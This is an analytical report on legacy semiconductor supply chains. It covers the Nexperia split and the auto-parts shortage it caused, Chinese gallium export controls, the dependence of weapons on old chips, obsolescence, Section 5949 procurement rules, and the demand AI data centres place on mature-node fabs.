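Nexperia and its Chinese unit disagree about how soon the missing wafers mattered. The headquarters estimated in November 2025 that the unit had enough wafers and finished products for several months. The unit said it had found new suppliers and could deliver "through the end of the year and beyond" (Cheng, 2025, *Nexperia's China unit pledges stable chip supply despite Dutch headwinds*). By August 2026, its chief executive was saying the unit had been left with no wafers to process.

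#### Lost production

The table is based on the Reuters investigation, Automotive Logistics' *Carmakers take matters into their own hands to address Nexperia semiconductor shortage* (2026), and an article in Lawfare, an American law and security publication.

| Company | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | Expected to build 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America, at a cost of about $969 million | Automotive Logistics |
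| Nissan | Built 2,300 fewer vehicles at a plant in Japan in November 2025, and also cut output of its Rogue SUV | Automotive Logistics, The Jerusalem Post |
| Bosch | Cut factory working hours and came within days of halting some production | The Jerusalem Post |
| Aumovio, ZF and Hella | Came within days of halting some production | The Jerusalem Post |
| Volkswagen and Volvo | Warned that factories might soon close | Lawfare |

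Honda's figure is a forecast from late 2025, and its final loss may differ. The forecast works out to about $8,800 per missing vehicle, while 500 Nexperia parts would cost about $9 at the company's average price.

Some European suppliers avoided a shutdown only because exports resumed in time. But the exemptions did not end the shortage, because Dongguan still lacked European wafers. The two halves of Nexperia would no longer arrange these shipments between themselves, so Nexperia began selling wafers directly to its customers, and some carmakers then shipped them to Dongguan for packaging. Lawfare reports that European carmakers did not find a workaround until January 2026, about three months after the ban began.

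In October 2025, Hazarika expected some short-term difficulties with requalification but thought substitution would be relatively straightforward, because Infineon, STMicroelectronics and several other companies make equivalent parts to common standards. He was right that equivalent parts exist but probably too optimistic about how long switching would take. Manufacturers often solder these chips directly into larger modules, and parts with the same specifications can behave differently in a vehicle. Hella was moving to second suppliers it had already qualified where it could, but a person in the industry told Reuters that testing and approving new ones could take up to a year.

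#### How each half replaced the other

The split left the Chinese half without European wafers for its packaging plants, and the Dutch half without enough packaging capacity for its wafers. Each needed most of a year to partly replace what it lacked.

Nexperia's Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and turned to Chinese manufacturers that use 12-inch wafers, which are larger than those from the company's European fabs. It announced small-batch production in March 2026, which *China Daily*, a state newspaper, described as 12-inch "mass production" in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Ma, 2026). The unit's head was more cautious in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). He said that in July and August the unit had gradually reached "risk production", an early stage in which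 a manufacturer makes chips before it has fully proved the process. He expected the unit's three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026.

The unit says it delivered more than 40 billion chips in the 11 months after the crisis began. At the old rate, Dongguan alone would have shipped about 70 billion in that time (0.7 × 110 × 11 ÷ 12). So the unit seems to have kept a little over half its normal volume, partly by using up its stocks. Industry insiders told Yicai that other makers of power chips had probably taken some of its market share.

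The Dutch half had spare floor space at its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, but *Nexperia ramps assembly capacity outside China* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that expanding them would take more than a year. The Dutch half also hired outside packaging companies. Its quarterly revenue rose from about $300 million at the start of 2026 to $356 million in the second quarter (Evertiq, *Nexperia reports 18% revenue growth in Q2*, 2026) and $389 million in the third (Compound Semiconductor, *Nexperia continues growth in Q3*).

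The third-quarter figure is about 76 percent of the whole company's quarterly average in 2024. But mainland China used to provide 48 percent of Nexperia's revenue, so the Dutch half now earns more than the undivided company earned outside China. Sales of unpackaged wafers and higher chip prices may account for some of this revenue, so it is an imperfect measure of how many finished chips customers are getting. The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *Nexperia CEO称与中国业务复合仍有希望* (2026), reported in November that output was still below demand.

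#### The split in December 2026

Nexperia's two halves remain separate. The company removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, effective October 2025, and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses. Before those losses, it made an operating profit of about $414 million. It is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of setting up a rival supply chain, according to Li (2026) in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

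On 11 November 2026, the Amsterdam court allowed its appointed officials to look for new investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Wingtech says it could be fined up to €300 million for disobeying. It also says the officials had proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took control of the rest, a plan it called "expropriation". The officials say they are not currently trying to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal force in China, where it is pursuing its own lawsuits.

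Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the company's Dutch and Chinese halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). He also said the Dutch business was gaining orders from customers who want a supply chain independent of China. A reunion becomes less valuable to both halves as each invests in replacing the other.

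### Mineral export controls and the trade truce

China can also disrupt chip production by withholding materials. It produces about 99 percent of the world's refined gallium, nearly 60 percent of its refined germanium and almost half of its mined antimony, according to *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. Gallium compounds go into radio and power chips. In 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, after the United States tightened its controls on chip technology, China banned almost all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. It also tightened its reviews of graphite exports. The US Geological Survey estimated that a ban on gallium and germanium alone could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in the chip industry.

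China added controls on rare earths in 2025 as the trade war escalated. At the end of October, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the 2024 mineral ban until 27 November 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it also suspended six sets of October 2025 controls until 10 November 2026.

The two governments described the mineral agreement differently. The White House said China would issue general licences that in practice removed all the controls imposed since 2023. China announced only a suspension of the 2024 ban and did not mention the older licence requirement. It also kept its ban on exports to American military users.

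China's exports of unwrought (unprocessed) gallium fell by 94 percent in 2025 and did not recover during at least the first six months of the suspension, according to Hart and Funaiole in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, a May 2026 CSIS analysis. The price of gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while prices inside China held steady. AXT, a producer of gallium arsenide wafers with plants in China, said it had generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none to send gallium arsenide to the United States.

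Hart and Funaiole suggest several possible reasons for the delay, including a backlog of licence applications, concern about military uses, a wish to help Chinese makers of gallium chips, and a wish to keep some bargaining power. They think the backlog explanation becomes less convincing the longer the delay lasts. AXT's experience also counts against it, since officials were processing applications for other countries.

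The evidence of harm is mostly high prices and missing licences, with little sign of closed factories. American imports of unwrought gallium rose in 2025 because companies bought more from Germany, Japan and other countries that recover it from chipmaking waste. But much of that waste originally came from Chinese gallium, and the supply of it is limited. Hart and Funaiole do not expect new gallium plants in the United States and elsewhere to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

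China extended its suspension of the export ban from November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on exports to military users stayed in force. The wider truce will end on 10 January unless the two governments renew it. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that they were negotiating an extension when Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on China. The suspension's short renewal leaves China free to restore the ban soon after the truce ends.

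### What a wider ban might do

The Nexperia case gives considerable support to those who see China's position in legacy chips as a threat. China stopped exports of ordinary civilian chips four days after a Dutch government order it disliked, and factories on three continents were soon cutting output or preparing to. The Dutch government suspended the order within two months. But China did not get everything it wanted, because the Amsterdam court still keeps Wingtech from controlling Nexperia.

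The Nexperia case is weaker evidence that China's new fabs are dangerous. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) echoes USTR's concern that Chinese overcapacity will displace foreign producers, and Chin argues that Nexperia shows the leverage China has already gained by investing in mature-node manufacturing. But Nexperia's wafers came mainly from Germany and Britain, and China's leverage over the company came from packaging. Another European fab would have helped little if it had also sent its wafers to Dongguan for packaging.

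Sceptics expected buyers to find substitutes, and they were only partly right. Some customers had second suppliers ready, but others needed months to find a workaround for one of the simplest products in the industry. Sceptics can still point out that the damage was far smaller than in 2021, that other companies made equivalent parts, and that China eased its ban after four weeks. The ban also hurt China, since Nexperia's Chinese plants lost volume and some foreign customers now look for suppliers with no Chinese links. These losses may make Beijing slower to impose another ban.

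A ban on all Chinese legacy chips would be much harder to manage than the Nexperia crisis. Nexperia's customers could turn to its competitors because China had not cut those companies off too. In a general ban, all buyers would want the same substitutes, and China has about a third of the world's mature-node capacity and 30 percent of its packaging capacity. Timing would also matter. According to van Gerven, the chip industry was still in a long downturn when the Nexperia crisis began. By September 2026, buyers were already competing for scarce mature-node chips.

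The delay would also vary by product. Replacing a standard transistor might take a few weeks with a qualified second supplier and up to a year without one. A microcontroller would probably take longer because of its software, and a chip that needed a new fab would take about two and a half years. These estimates are for single products. A general ban would lengthen the delays by overloading the engineers and laboratories that test replacements.

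China would probably find a selective ban more useful than a general one. It could limit its own losses by exempting friendly countries and most civilian buyers. It could also tighten or relax export licensing as negotiations went on, roughly as it has done with gallium. Foreign companies would face repeated, unpredictable shortages, which would give them less reason to pay for a permanent replacement than a complete ban would.

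Stockpiles are well suited to shortages of this kind. The cheapest chips cost little to stockpile, although industry consultants told Reuters that resilience is expensive. Bosch buys about €200 million of Nexperia products a year, so six months' supply would tie up about €100 million. At 6 percent interest, that would cost about €6 million a year, plus storage. Deciding what to store is a bigger problem than the cost, because many manufacturers do not know which of their chips pass through China.

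## Legacy chips in weapons and military supply

Armed forces buy few chips by the standards of the electronics industry, but they need the same ones for decades. Almost every modern weapon contains legacy chips. Most products with a defence use in the US Commerce Department's survey probably contain at least one legacy chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. China could try to withhold such chips or tamper with them, but the best-documented problem so far is that chipmakers stop making old chips while weapons still need them.

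### Why weapons use old chips

Engineers choose a weapon's chips years before it enters service, and it may then stay in use for 30 or 40 years. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* reports that many chips in today's weapons are older than those in the 8-bit Nintendo games console from the 1980s.

Replacing an old chip usually means redesigning and requalifying the system around it. A newer chip may run at a lower voltage, so engineers have to change the circuit board. It may also run faster, which can disrupt software that depends on exact timing. Engineers then have to repeat the tests for heat, vibration and electrical interference, and sometimes flight tests or live firings.

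Weapons makers cannot spread such costs over millions of units, as phone makers can. Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors* notes that Apple shipped 225 million phones in 2022, while Lockheed Martin had built fewer than 1,000 F-35 fighters in total by the time it was published. An F-35 has more than 3,000 chips, according to Defense Daily's *Hopes High for CHIPS Act to Help Advance U.S. Semiconductors for Defense*, so 1,000 aircraft need about 3 million, which Nexperia ships in about 15 minutes.

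Harsh conditions also favour older processes, though not always. Military chips commonly have to work from −55 to 125 °C, compared with 0 to 70 °C for many consumer chips. Transistors leak more current as they heat up, and very small ones tend to leak more to begin with.

Satellites and some missiles must also withstand radiation. A single particle can leave a trail of charge that flips a stored bit, generally more easily in small transistors because they store each bit with less charge. But radiation also gradually builds up charge in a chip's insulating layers, and newer chips often withstand this better because their insulation is thinner and traps less. An old node therefore does not guarantee radiation tolerance, which manufacturers achieve mainly through special designs and materials. They then keep a proven process for many years. The RAD750, the processor in NASA's Perseverance rover,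 is made on a process of 150 nm or larger.

Many military chips would gain little from a newer node. US Air Force weapons use tens of thousands of different types of chip, including analogue and radio-frequency ones, according to the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019). A radar transmitter, for example, needs transistors that produce high power at high frequencies. Like power chips, these transistors improve mostly through new materials, such as gallium nitride.

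Some weapons have old chips simply because nobody has updated them. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses Pentagon on Using Outdated Chips*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, quotes his complaint that some of the most advanced weapons rely on chips "sometimes decades behind the state-of-the-art technology". He worried that the military was moving too slowly to newer and more secure fabs. His criticism applies best to processors and memory, which improve with each node.

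### The chips in an anti-tank missile

The Javelin, a shoulder-fired missile that entered American service in 1996, has more than 250 chips, according to Defense Daily. The full parts list is not public, but the missile's functions show what kinds of chips it needs.

| Task | Chips needed | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| See the target's heat | Infrared detector and a chip that reads each pixel | Detector material and low electrical noise |
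| Turn the image into numbers | Amplifiers and analogue-to-digital converters | Precision |
| Follow the target and choose a path | Processor, memory and programmable logic | Computing speed |
| Sense the missile's own motion | Motion sensors and their amplifiers | Precision |
| Move the fins | Motor drivers and power transistors | Ability to carry heavy currents |
| Supply steady voltages | Regulators and diodes | Reliability |
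| Arm and detonate the warhead | High-voltage switches and safety circuits | Reliability |

Only target tracking would benefit much from a leading-edge chip. A designer starting over today might choose a far more powerful processor for that task, but would probably still use mature-node chips for nearly everything else.

### The claim that 99.5 percent of systems depend on legacy chips

The Jamestown Foundation attributes the 99.5 percent figure to the US Defense Department, but the figure appears to come from a remark by Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer and former Commerce Department official. The Wilson Center's *Looking Deeper*, a summary of a panel discussion, quotes her as saying that "about 99.5%" of the department's mission-critical capabilities "depend on legacy chips". The summary gives no data or method for the figure and does not attribute it to the Defense Department. Nikakhtar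 may have known of an internal estimate, but outsiders cannot check it.

She also said that legacy chips make up 95 percent of the commercial market. The Congressional Research Service's figures are lower by both volume and value, so her numbers may have been rough.

The claim is nevertheless almost certainly close to the truth, because a system depends on legacy chips if it needs even one to work. If a designer picked chips at random from all those sold in 2023, 88 percent of which were legacy chips, a system with three chips would have a 99.8 percent chance (1 − 0.12³) of containing at least one legacy chip. For a Javelin with 250 chips, the chance would be practically 100 percent. Designers do not pick chips at random, but almost any electronic system needs a legacy chip such as a voltage regulator or a power transistor.

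By the same reasoning, the figure is not very informative. It would be about as high for cars, washing machines or AI servers, and it does not show how many of a weapon's chips are old, who made them or how hard they would be to replace. MilitarySpot's *Sustainment Office Supports Microelectronics Vision* quotes a more modest statement by David Flowers, a Pentagon microelectronics official, that secure access to established chip technologies was critical to sustaining "multiple" military systems.

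### Chinese chips in defence products

The Commerce Department survey provides better evidence about where the chips come from. About 24 percent of the products companies listed had a known use in the defence industry. Companies were markedly less likely to know of Chinese-made chips in these products than in their others, and more likely to expect to find none. Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that most of the defence products probably contained at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry.

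Companies could name the foundry for only 23 percent of the defence products that they knew or expected to contain such chips. Most suppliers of defence products did not know where their chips were made. This makes the danger hard to judge, because a product might contain a chip from SMIC, which the US government treats as a security threat, or from a less controversial company.

The survey is probably better evidence about the equipment in offices, vehicles and factories than about guidance systems, and it does not show that most American missiles contain Chinese chips. Its respondents came from many industries besides defence, and a "defence product" could be an ordinary item that a military contractor also buys. About 72 percent of all the listed products had some use in government supply chains, but sales to those supply chains made up only 10 percent of the total.

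*Greater Effort Needed to Curtail U.S. Dependence on Chinese Microelectronics*, an opinion article in Defense Daily, cites a much lower figure. The data company Govini found Chinese-sourced components in the supply chains of 9 percent of top-tier defence subcontractors. Govini counted companies rather than products, and its figure may also be low because supplier databases often miss chips inside ready-made modules.

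### Denial of supply

China has already cut off some American military suppliers, though the clearest cases involve goods other than chips. It still bans gallium exports to American military users. In October 2024, it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that supplies the US Army, and cut off its Chinese-made batteries. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone while it looked for other suppliers. The Nexperia ban affected ordinary legacy chips, but the documented harm was mainly to carmakers and their suppliers.

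A ban on selling legacy chips to weapons makers would be harder for China to enforce because most chips pass through distributors and module makers, whereas Skydio bought a distinctive part directly. The poor records that worry American officials would also make it difficult for Chinese officials to trace which chips end up in weapons. To be sure of stopping those chips, China would have to restrict sales to many civilian buyers too, at much greater cost to itself.

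The quantities involved are also small enough for other countries to replace. Kirkman and colleagues estimate that the United States has 7.5 percent of the world's capacity for legacy logic chips, or about 315,000 twelve-inch wafers a month. If each wafer yields 1,000 chips, the 3 million chips in 1,000 F-35s would take 3,000 wafers, about 1 percent of US monthly capacity. Many of those chips are not logic chips, but the comparison shows that the number of wafers is not the main constraint. The Defense Production Act also allows the US government to make American companies fill military orders first.

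It is harder to find a fab with the right process and an owner willing to adapt it for a small order. One chip supplier told the Bureau of Industry and Security that it knew of no cost-effective American foundry with enough capacity at 22 or 40 nm. The chips also need circuit boards. According to the Defense Daily opinion article, the number of circuit-board companies in the United States has fallen from more than 2,000 in the late 1990s to 145, which can meet routine military demand but could not expand quickly in a crisis.

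Stockpiles would cover much of this risk for the weapons themselves. Building 4,000 Javelins a year would take about 1 million chips, which would cost $10 million at an average of $10 each. But armed forces also depend on civilian trucks, hospitals, power grids and telephone networks, and no affordable military stockpile could protect all of those from a general ban.

### Tampering

A foundry receives the complete layout of a chip, so someone there could add a hidden circuit before production. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated this on a processor they had made at 65 nm, a mature node. They added a tiny capacitor that gained a little charge each time a program performed an unusual operation. When an attacker's program repeated the operation often enough, the capacitor filled up and switched on a setting that gave the program full control of the processor. Ordinary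 tests would be very unlikely to trigger the circuit by accident, and it was so small that an inspector could easily miss it.

This experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not that any foundry has carried it out on a weapon's chips. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed US purchasing rule, warns of "numerous opportunities" to insert hidden hardware or malicious software during production, but gives no example of a Chinese foundry doing so. The lack of an example is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since governments might keep such a discovery secret and a well-hidden circuit might never be found.

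Suspicious circuits can be hard to interpret. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into a programmable chip with military uses. News reports at first blamed China, but an American company had designed the chip, and other security experts thought the feature was probably left over from testing.

Counterfeit chips are a well-documented problem in military supply. In 2012, a US Senate inquiry reported finding about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Most of the parts that investigators could trace came from China. Counterfeiters typically removed old chips from scrapped equipment, cleaned them and printed new markings on them. They did this for money rather than to obtain military secrets, but a worn-out chip can still make a weapon fail.

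The danger from a hidden circuit also depends on the type of chip. A diode handles no data, so a saboteur could do little except make it fail early. A microcontroller or programmable logic chip runs code and may communicate with other systems, so it is a much more useful target. A foundry that makes a standard chip for thousands of customers usually cannot tell which ones will go into weapons. Custom military chips are easier to target, which is one reason governments try to have them made by suppliers they trust.

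#### Trusted suppliers

The Pentagon began building a system of trusted suppliers after calling for a strategy in 2003. It approves companies to design, make, package or test sensitive chips under security controls. According to the National Academies' 2019 study, "trusted" means confidence that a part contains nothing malicious, while "assured" means that someone has verified that it does what it should and nothing more.

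IBM was the first main trusted foundry. In 2015 it stopped making chips and transferred its fabs to GlobalFoundries, which was owned by Abu Dhabi, so even a trusted source can change owners or close. GlobalFoundries' fab in Malta, New York, is now the most advanced large-scale trusted foundry, according to ORF America. A 2025 study by National Defense University students calls the company an important supplier of secure legacy chips.

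The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concluded, however, that the programme had limited the department's opportunities to work with other companies, and that the military needed to adapt to commercial fabs. A commercial foundry has little reason to accept the added cost of special security procedures for a tiny customer. A Department of Defense budget document for 2015 put the military's share of the world chip market at less than 0.1 percent.

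One solution is to combine orders. Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy* (2025) describes a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started in 1981 to put several customers' designs on the same wafer so that they could share its cost. In 2022, a Department of Defense presentation proposed similarly combining demand from users who need secure chips. It estimated that weapons accounted for about 1 percent of American chip demand, but that weapons, banks, hospitals, power grids and other such users together accounted for about 24 percent. Foundries would have much more reason to serve a market of that size if those users were willing to pay extra for security.

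### Obsolescence

Commercial fabs regularly retire old processes, and the military is too small a customer to stop them. The 2015 budget document says the department often needs legacy chips long after commercial foundries have stopped making them.

The United States sent large numbers of Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to Ukraine in 2022, but Raytheon, which makes them, could not quickly replace them. The company's chief executive, Greg Hayes, said that the Pentagon had not bought any Stingers for about 18 years and that some components were no longer on the market. Raytheon had to redesign some of the electronics in the missile's seeker before it could greatly increase production, even though no foreign government had withheld parts.

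Before discontinuing a chip, manufacturers usually notify customers and give them several months to place a final order. The military can then make a lifetime purchase, buying as many chips as it expects to need for the rest of the weapon's service. Suppose it has 1,000 radars with four of the chips in each, and 3 percent of the chips fail every year. Over 30 years, it would need 3,600 spares (1,000 × 4 × 0.03 × 30). If the government then kept the radars for another ten years, it would be 1,200 chips short, long after the production line had closed.

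Such mistakes are common enough to plan for. According to the budget document, tight budgets were making the department keep weapons longer than it had intended, while heavy use in combat was wearing them out faster. Chips can also deteriorate in storage, and money spent on spares in advance is wasted if the weapon is retired early.

When stocks of a discontinued chip run out, the military can look for leftover chips, redesign the circuit board or pay someone to recreate the chip. Buying on the open market increases the risk of counterfeits, so obsolescence can cause security problems as well as shortages. The Pentagon's own microelectronics centre in California, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, can also make some discontinued chips in small numbers.

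Private companies do similar work. In June 2026, Phoenix Semiconductor (2026) announced a contract from the US Defense Logistics Agency to recreate a chip for the system that launches and recovers aircraft on Nimitz-class carriers, along with three other components. The first of these ships entered service in 1975. Phoenix's chief executive says its method avoids "multi-million-dollar redesigns and years of delay". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the contract shows that the Navy still needs a chip it can no longer simply order.

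China's expansion of legacy chip production could make obsolescence worse by lowering prices until Western companies close more of their old lines. It could also keep some old processes available, but the US military would not want to rely on Chinese production for sensitive parts.

### Section 5949

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from certain companies. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) lists these companies as SMIC and the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. All three are also on the Pentagon's June 2026 list of Chinese military companies, according to the Taiwanese news site TechNews.

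For critical systems, the ban also covers products that merely use another product with a banned chip. The FAR Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone containing a banned chip.

The law is narrower than the ban on "China-sourced chips" that Rhodium Group described. It does not name Hua Hong, although SMIC and Hua Hong together made 78 percent of the chips that surveyed American suppliers bought from Chinese-owned foundries. The Commerce and Defense secretaries can add companies with ties to a government of concern. The law also does not automatically cover a European chip packaged at a Chinese plant, so it would not have prevented the Nexperia shortage.

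#### The proposed rules

The FAR Council published its proposed rules in February 2026 and accepted comments until 20 April. It had apparently not issued final rules by early December, about a year before the ban begins. Under the proposal, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its chips before bidding and certify that its products contained no banned chips. If it found any, it would have to disclose them so that the agency could decide whether an exception applied or seek a waiver. A contractor that discovered a banned chip later would have 72 hours to report it, although the law allows up to 60 days.

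The ban would largely exempt existing weapons, so it would affect new purchases long before it had much effect on weapons already in service. Agencies would not have to remove banned chips from equipment they bought before the deadline, and could keep using such chips as spares for as long as the equipment lasted. Commercial products with no available alternative would have another year, until December 2028. Agency heads could also grant renewable waivers of up to two years if no compliant product was available at a reasonable price and the waiver did not endanger national security.

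The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, objected that the rules were too broad and that American chip production was growing too slowly to meet the deadline (PSC, 2026). It also warned that volatile component markets could make approved substitutes hard to obtain, and the shortage of mature-node chips later in 2026 gives that warning some support. The council asked for clearer definitions and waiver procedures, more time to report discoveries and more protection for small businesses.

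The government estimates that compliance will cost $530 million in the first year and $1.86 billion over ten years. These figures may be too low. The government assumes that 5 percent of the prime contractors and subcontractors that have to check their products will need to disclose banned chips, and it calculates that 5 percent as 2,295 companies. But 2,295 is 5 percent of the 45,900 prime contractors alone. Including the estimated 229,500 subcontractors would give 13,770 companies, six times as many. If the average cost per company stayed the same, the first-year estimate for replacing and redesigning products would rise from $267 million to about $1.6 billion.

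The 5 percent assumption is uncertain. In the Commerce survey, 38 percent of companies knew that they used chips from Chinese-owned foundries, although the ban does not cover some of those foundries.

Companies' ignorance of their own supply chains also makes enforcement harder. In 2024, the FAR Council considered making bidders identify the companies and plants that designed, made, packaged and tested each product's chips, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Chips on the Table* (2024). The 2026 proposal does not require a parts list, because few companies keep suitable lists and compiling them would be expensive. A company could therefore make an honest inquiry, learn nothing from its distributors and certify a product that contains SMIC chips. The rule would still encourage suppliers to keep better records, since contractors would have to pass its terms on to their subcontractors.

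### Western chips in Russian weapons

Russia's war against Ukraine has tested whether governments can deny legacy chips to an army. Western companies make many of the chips in Russian weapons, and the United States and its allies greatly tightened their export controls after the invasion in February 2022. Yet Ukrainian investigators have continued to find these chips in the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones.

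*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, four American companies whose products were often found in Russian weapons. It concluded that American chips were still guiding and powering those weapons almost three years into the war. Stockpiles from before the invasion cannot explain all of this, because the research group Conflict Armament Research had found that some components in Russian weapons were made after it.

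The chips reach Russia through intermediaries, typically when a manufacturer sells to a distributor, which sells to a trading company in a third country, which sends them on to Russia. The subcommittee asked the companies for data on their exports to ten countries with suspected intermediaries, including China, Turkey, Kazakhstan and Finland. A missile needs only a few hundred chips, so one box can supply many missiles. Most of the chips also have civilian uses in cars or appliances.

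Weak enforcement made smuggling easier. The subcommittee found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had gained many new duties since 2010 but little extra money. Its main computer systems dated from 2006, and it could afford only a limited number of checks on foreign buyers. The bureau also let chip companies decide how to prevent diversion, and had not imposed large enough fines. Better enforcement would probably have stopped more chips, but it would not have solved the problem of small, cheap goods passing through several countries.

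The presence of Western chips does not prove that the controls failed completely, because investigators can examine only the weapons that Russia built, not those it could not build for lack of parts. Smuggled chips can also cost more, arrive late and be faulty. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported in October 2022 that the share of defective chips in shipments from China had risen from 2 to 40 percent since the invasion.

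A Chinese ban aimed only at American weapons makers would probably be evaded in much the same way, and American companies could often buy substitutes legally from allied countries. But the United States would find smuggled chips harder to use than Russia does. The US military tries to trace parts to avoid counterfeits, and Section 5949 will forbid new purchases of products that contain SMIC chips, regardless of how the chips were obtained. China could also stop exports to all buyers, which would leave intermediaries with only existing stocks to resell. Western governments never tried that against Russia and kept allowing sales of the same chips to the rest of the world.

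## Legacy chips in AI data centres and the shortage of 2026

An AI accelerator cannot work without dozens of legacy chips around it. In 2026, demand for these chips and cuts to mature-node capacity at TSMC and Samsung turned a surplus of that capacity into a shortage. Chinese foundries have gained a lot from the shortage, but so have their competitors in Taiwan and South Korea.

### What an AI server takes from mature fabs

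The accelerators, main processors and network switch chips in an AI data centre come from leading-edge fabs, but most of the chips that support them do not. *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports dozens of supporting chips for each AI chip.

| Task | Chips | Why an older process is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Convert and switch power | Power management chips, power transistors | Heavy currents need large transistors |
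| Manage the server | Management controller, microcontrollers | The computing work is light |
| Monitor conditions | Temperature, current and voltage sensors | Precision matters more than size |
| Keep time | Oscillators, clock generators | Low electrical noise matters more than size |
| Send data by light | Photonic chips, signal amplifiers | The channels that guide light are hundreds of nanometres wide |
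| Control other parts | Programmable logic at 40 or 28 nm | The tasks are fairly simple |
| Join accelerator and memory | Silicon interposer | It carries wiring and usually has no transistors |

A server's management controller is a small computer that lets operators monitor and restart the server even when its main processor is off. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* reports that TSMC is cutting its old 12-inch capacity cautiously, partly because customers for its advanced chips still need that capacity for these controllers and for photonic chips.

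The interposer is a thin slice of silicon under the accelerator and its high-bandwidth memory. It connects them with wires much finer than a circuit board can carry. Foundries make interposers at 65 or 55 nm, according to TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026). Some newer packages use small silicon bridges instead of a full slice, but these also come from mature production lines.

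#### Powering one accelerator

Power in watts is voltage multiplied by current, so an accelerator that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs 1,250 amperes. Supplying that current takes about 25 power stages of 50 amperes each.

Server racks often distribute power at around 50 volts, where 1,000 watts takes only 20 amperes. Converters bring this down to about 12 volts, and power stages close to the accelerator lower it to 0.8 volts. Each stage has two power transistors and a circuit that drives them. One transistor connects a coil to the 12-volt supply for about a fifteenth of the time (0.8 ÷ 12), and the other connects it to ground for the rest. They switch hundreds of thousands of times a second, and the coil and some capacitors smooth the pulses into a steady voltage.

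Designers use many stages because the power a conductor loses as heat rises with the square of the current. If all 1,250 amperes went through one path with a resistance of a thousandth of an ohm, the path would lose about 1,560 watts, more than the accelerator uses. If 25 such paths carried 50 amperes each, every path would lose 2.5 watts, for a total of about 63 watts.

An accelerator needs fewer power stages if each one can carry more current, but designers also add spare stages because the current an accelerator draws can jump suddenly. At 25 stages per accelerator, a server with eight accelerators needs 200, not counting the power chips for its processors, memory and network cards.

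#### How many wafers this takes

AI accelerators need many power stages, but these use little silicon. If each stage takes 20 square millimetres, an 8-inch wafer yields about 1,500. Ten million accelerators with 25 stages each would need 250 million stages, or about 167,000 wafers. SMIC alone can process about 13.4 million 8-inch equivalent wafers a year, so this would take little more than 1 percent of its capacity.

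Interposers take far more wafer capacity. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) reports that TSMC has raised its capacity target for CoWoS, its main method of joining accelerators to memory, to 125,000 wafers a month. If every CoWoS package used a full silicon interposer, TSMC would need 125,000 twelve-inch interposer wafers a month, equal in area to about 281,000 eight-inch wafers, or a quarter of SMIC's capacity. The actual number is lower because some packages use bridges instead.

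These examples cover only part of the demand, because AI hardware also needs power chips in its storage, cooling and power supplies. But they make it doubtful that accelerators alone filled the world's old fabs. Foundries that attribute their full order books to AI often count much more than accelerators. Hua Hong's chairman, Bai Peng, says AI has lifted demand for more than half of the end products that use the company's chips, according to 第一财经's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026).

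### From price cutting to shortage

Mature-node foundries competed hard on price from 2023 to 2025, and those in China cut prices most aggressively, according to Chen's *AI demand lifts UMC, VIS, PSMC revenue* (2026). Chinese foundries were also the first to recover. Orders for AI server power chips and Chinese customers' switch to domestic suppliers filled some of their 8-inch fabs from mid-2025, and they raised prices in the second half of that year. TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) adds that once those fabs were full, some orders moved to South Korea.

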